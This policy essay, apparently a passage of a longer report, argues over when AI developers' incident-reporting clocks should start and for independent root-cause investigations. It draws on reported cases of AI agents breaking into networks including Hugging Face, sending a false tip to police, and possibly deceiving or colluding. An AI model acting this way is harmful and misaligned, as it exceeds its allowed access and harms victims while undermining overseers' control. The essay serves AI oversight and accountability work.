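A reporting duty that begins on discovery can reward a developer for not looking. Such a duty would count only the last nine of the 81 days between the Philadelphia tip and the call to the police. If SB 53 had covered the tip, Anthropic would have met the law's deadline. A developer that deleted its transcripts after a month and never searched them would have discovered nothing and had no duty to report, while Anthropic's search led to a public rebuke.

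A duty that begins on reasonable belief makes it harder to put off the final conclusion. A regulator can use alerts and messages to determine when staff knew enough. At OpenAI, the regulator could have pointed to June 27, when responders knew that agents were using the package server to move through the network. A company would have to decide whose knowledge counts, because those responders knew things that the leaders of the July 5 response didn't.

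Starting the clock earlier also produces more reports that turn out to be wrong. Regulators can accept this if they let developers correct or withdraw an early report without penalty. European data protection authorities take a middle position. They consider an organization "aware" of a breach once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that one occurred, and they allow it to investigate briefly before that.

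Neither approach works if a developer keeps no records, because the developer never learns the facts that would support a belief. US health data rules address this problem by treating a breach as discovered on the first day the organization knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. For an AI developer, reasonable diligence could mean keeping transcripts for a set period and searching them for unexpected internet access.

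### Why a developer shouldn't be its own only investigator

A developer that investigates its own agents decides which transcripts to search, what counts as an incident and how serious it was. It also has reasons to prefer less serious findings. ABC News reports that the Hugging Face intrusion has already led to a lawsuit against OpenAI, and anything the company publishes could help the other side.

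Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report doesn't say how many incidents there were, how many transcripts were reviewed or what share of runs misbehaved. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether the false tip was one of three such cases or one of 3,000. But Anthropic volunteered a case that no victim had reported, which is some evidence of good faith.

Hiring an expert doesn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts hired to help the company's outside lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way, partly because American courts may let them keep work done for their lawyers confidential. CrowdStrike could validate OpenAI's findings, but the public depends on OpenAI to learn what CrowdStrike found.

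The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a more independent arrangement, which METR proposed in July 2026. Developers would log every incident in which an agent acts against its users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the worst in depth. Outside researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already counted 44 incidents in its study of four developers that spring, so a developer would need to choose which ones to investigate in depth.

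An investigation would first establish what the agents did, whether they deceived people or colluded, and which safeguards were in place. It would then look for the cause, such as a training run that had rewarded similar behavior. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough investigations, they would also retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behavior changed. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower first investigations so that basic facts can be released sooner.

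METR's work at OpenAI fell well short of this. METR originally had two days on site, and OpenAI invited its team back twice, for six days in total. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from June 26 to July 13. The scope excluded the training incidents in May, the attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. METR therefore couldn't examine why staff let the evaluation continue on June 27 or how OpenAI identified its own agents.

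OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. To protect itself, METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR accepted no payment apart from the free computing.

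METR depends on good relationships with developers, and its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They write that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who needs a developer's invitation will face the same pressure.

Even so, outside review has improved the evidence twice. METR's objections led OpenAI to supply more transcripts, and Anthropic's staff found the overlooked January break-in while assembling transcripts for METR.

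Developers have some fair objections to involving outsiders. Transcripts contain working credentials, attack methods and trade secrets, and each additional reader could leak them. Outsiders also take up the time of staff who are trying to contain the incident, and they can't help with a decision that has to be made in 30 minutes. The developer should involve them later, when the runs have stopped, the victim knows, and it is preparing a full public account.

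US law solves part of the access problem in aviation by letting the National Transportation Safety Board demand evidence after a crash without an airline's invitation. The airline and the manufacturer supply experts, but the board writes the report and doesn't decide who is liable. Courts can't admit its conclusions about the cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight them. An equivalent body for AI would be free of the pressure METR describes, but it would need the legal power to make a developer preserve its transcripts and network logs from the first day.
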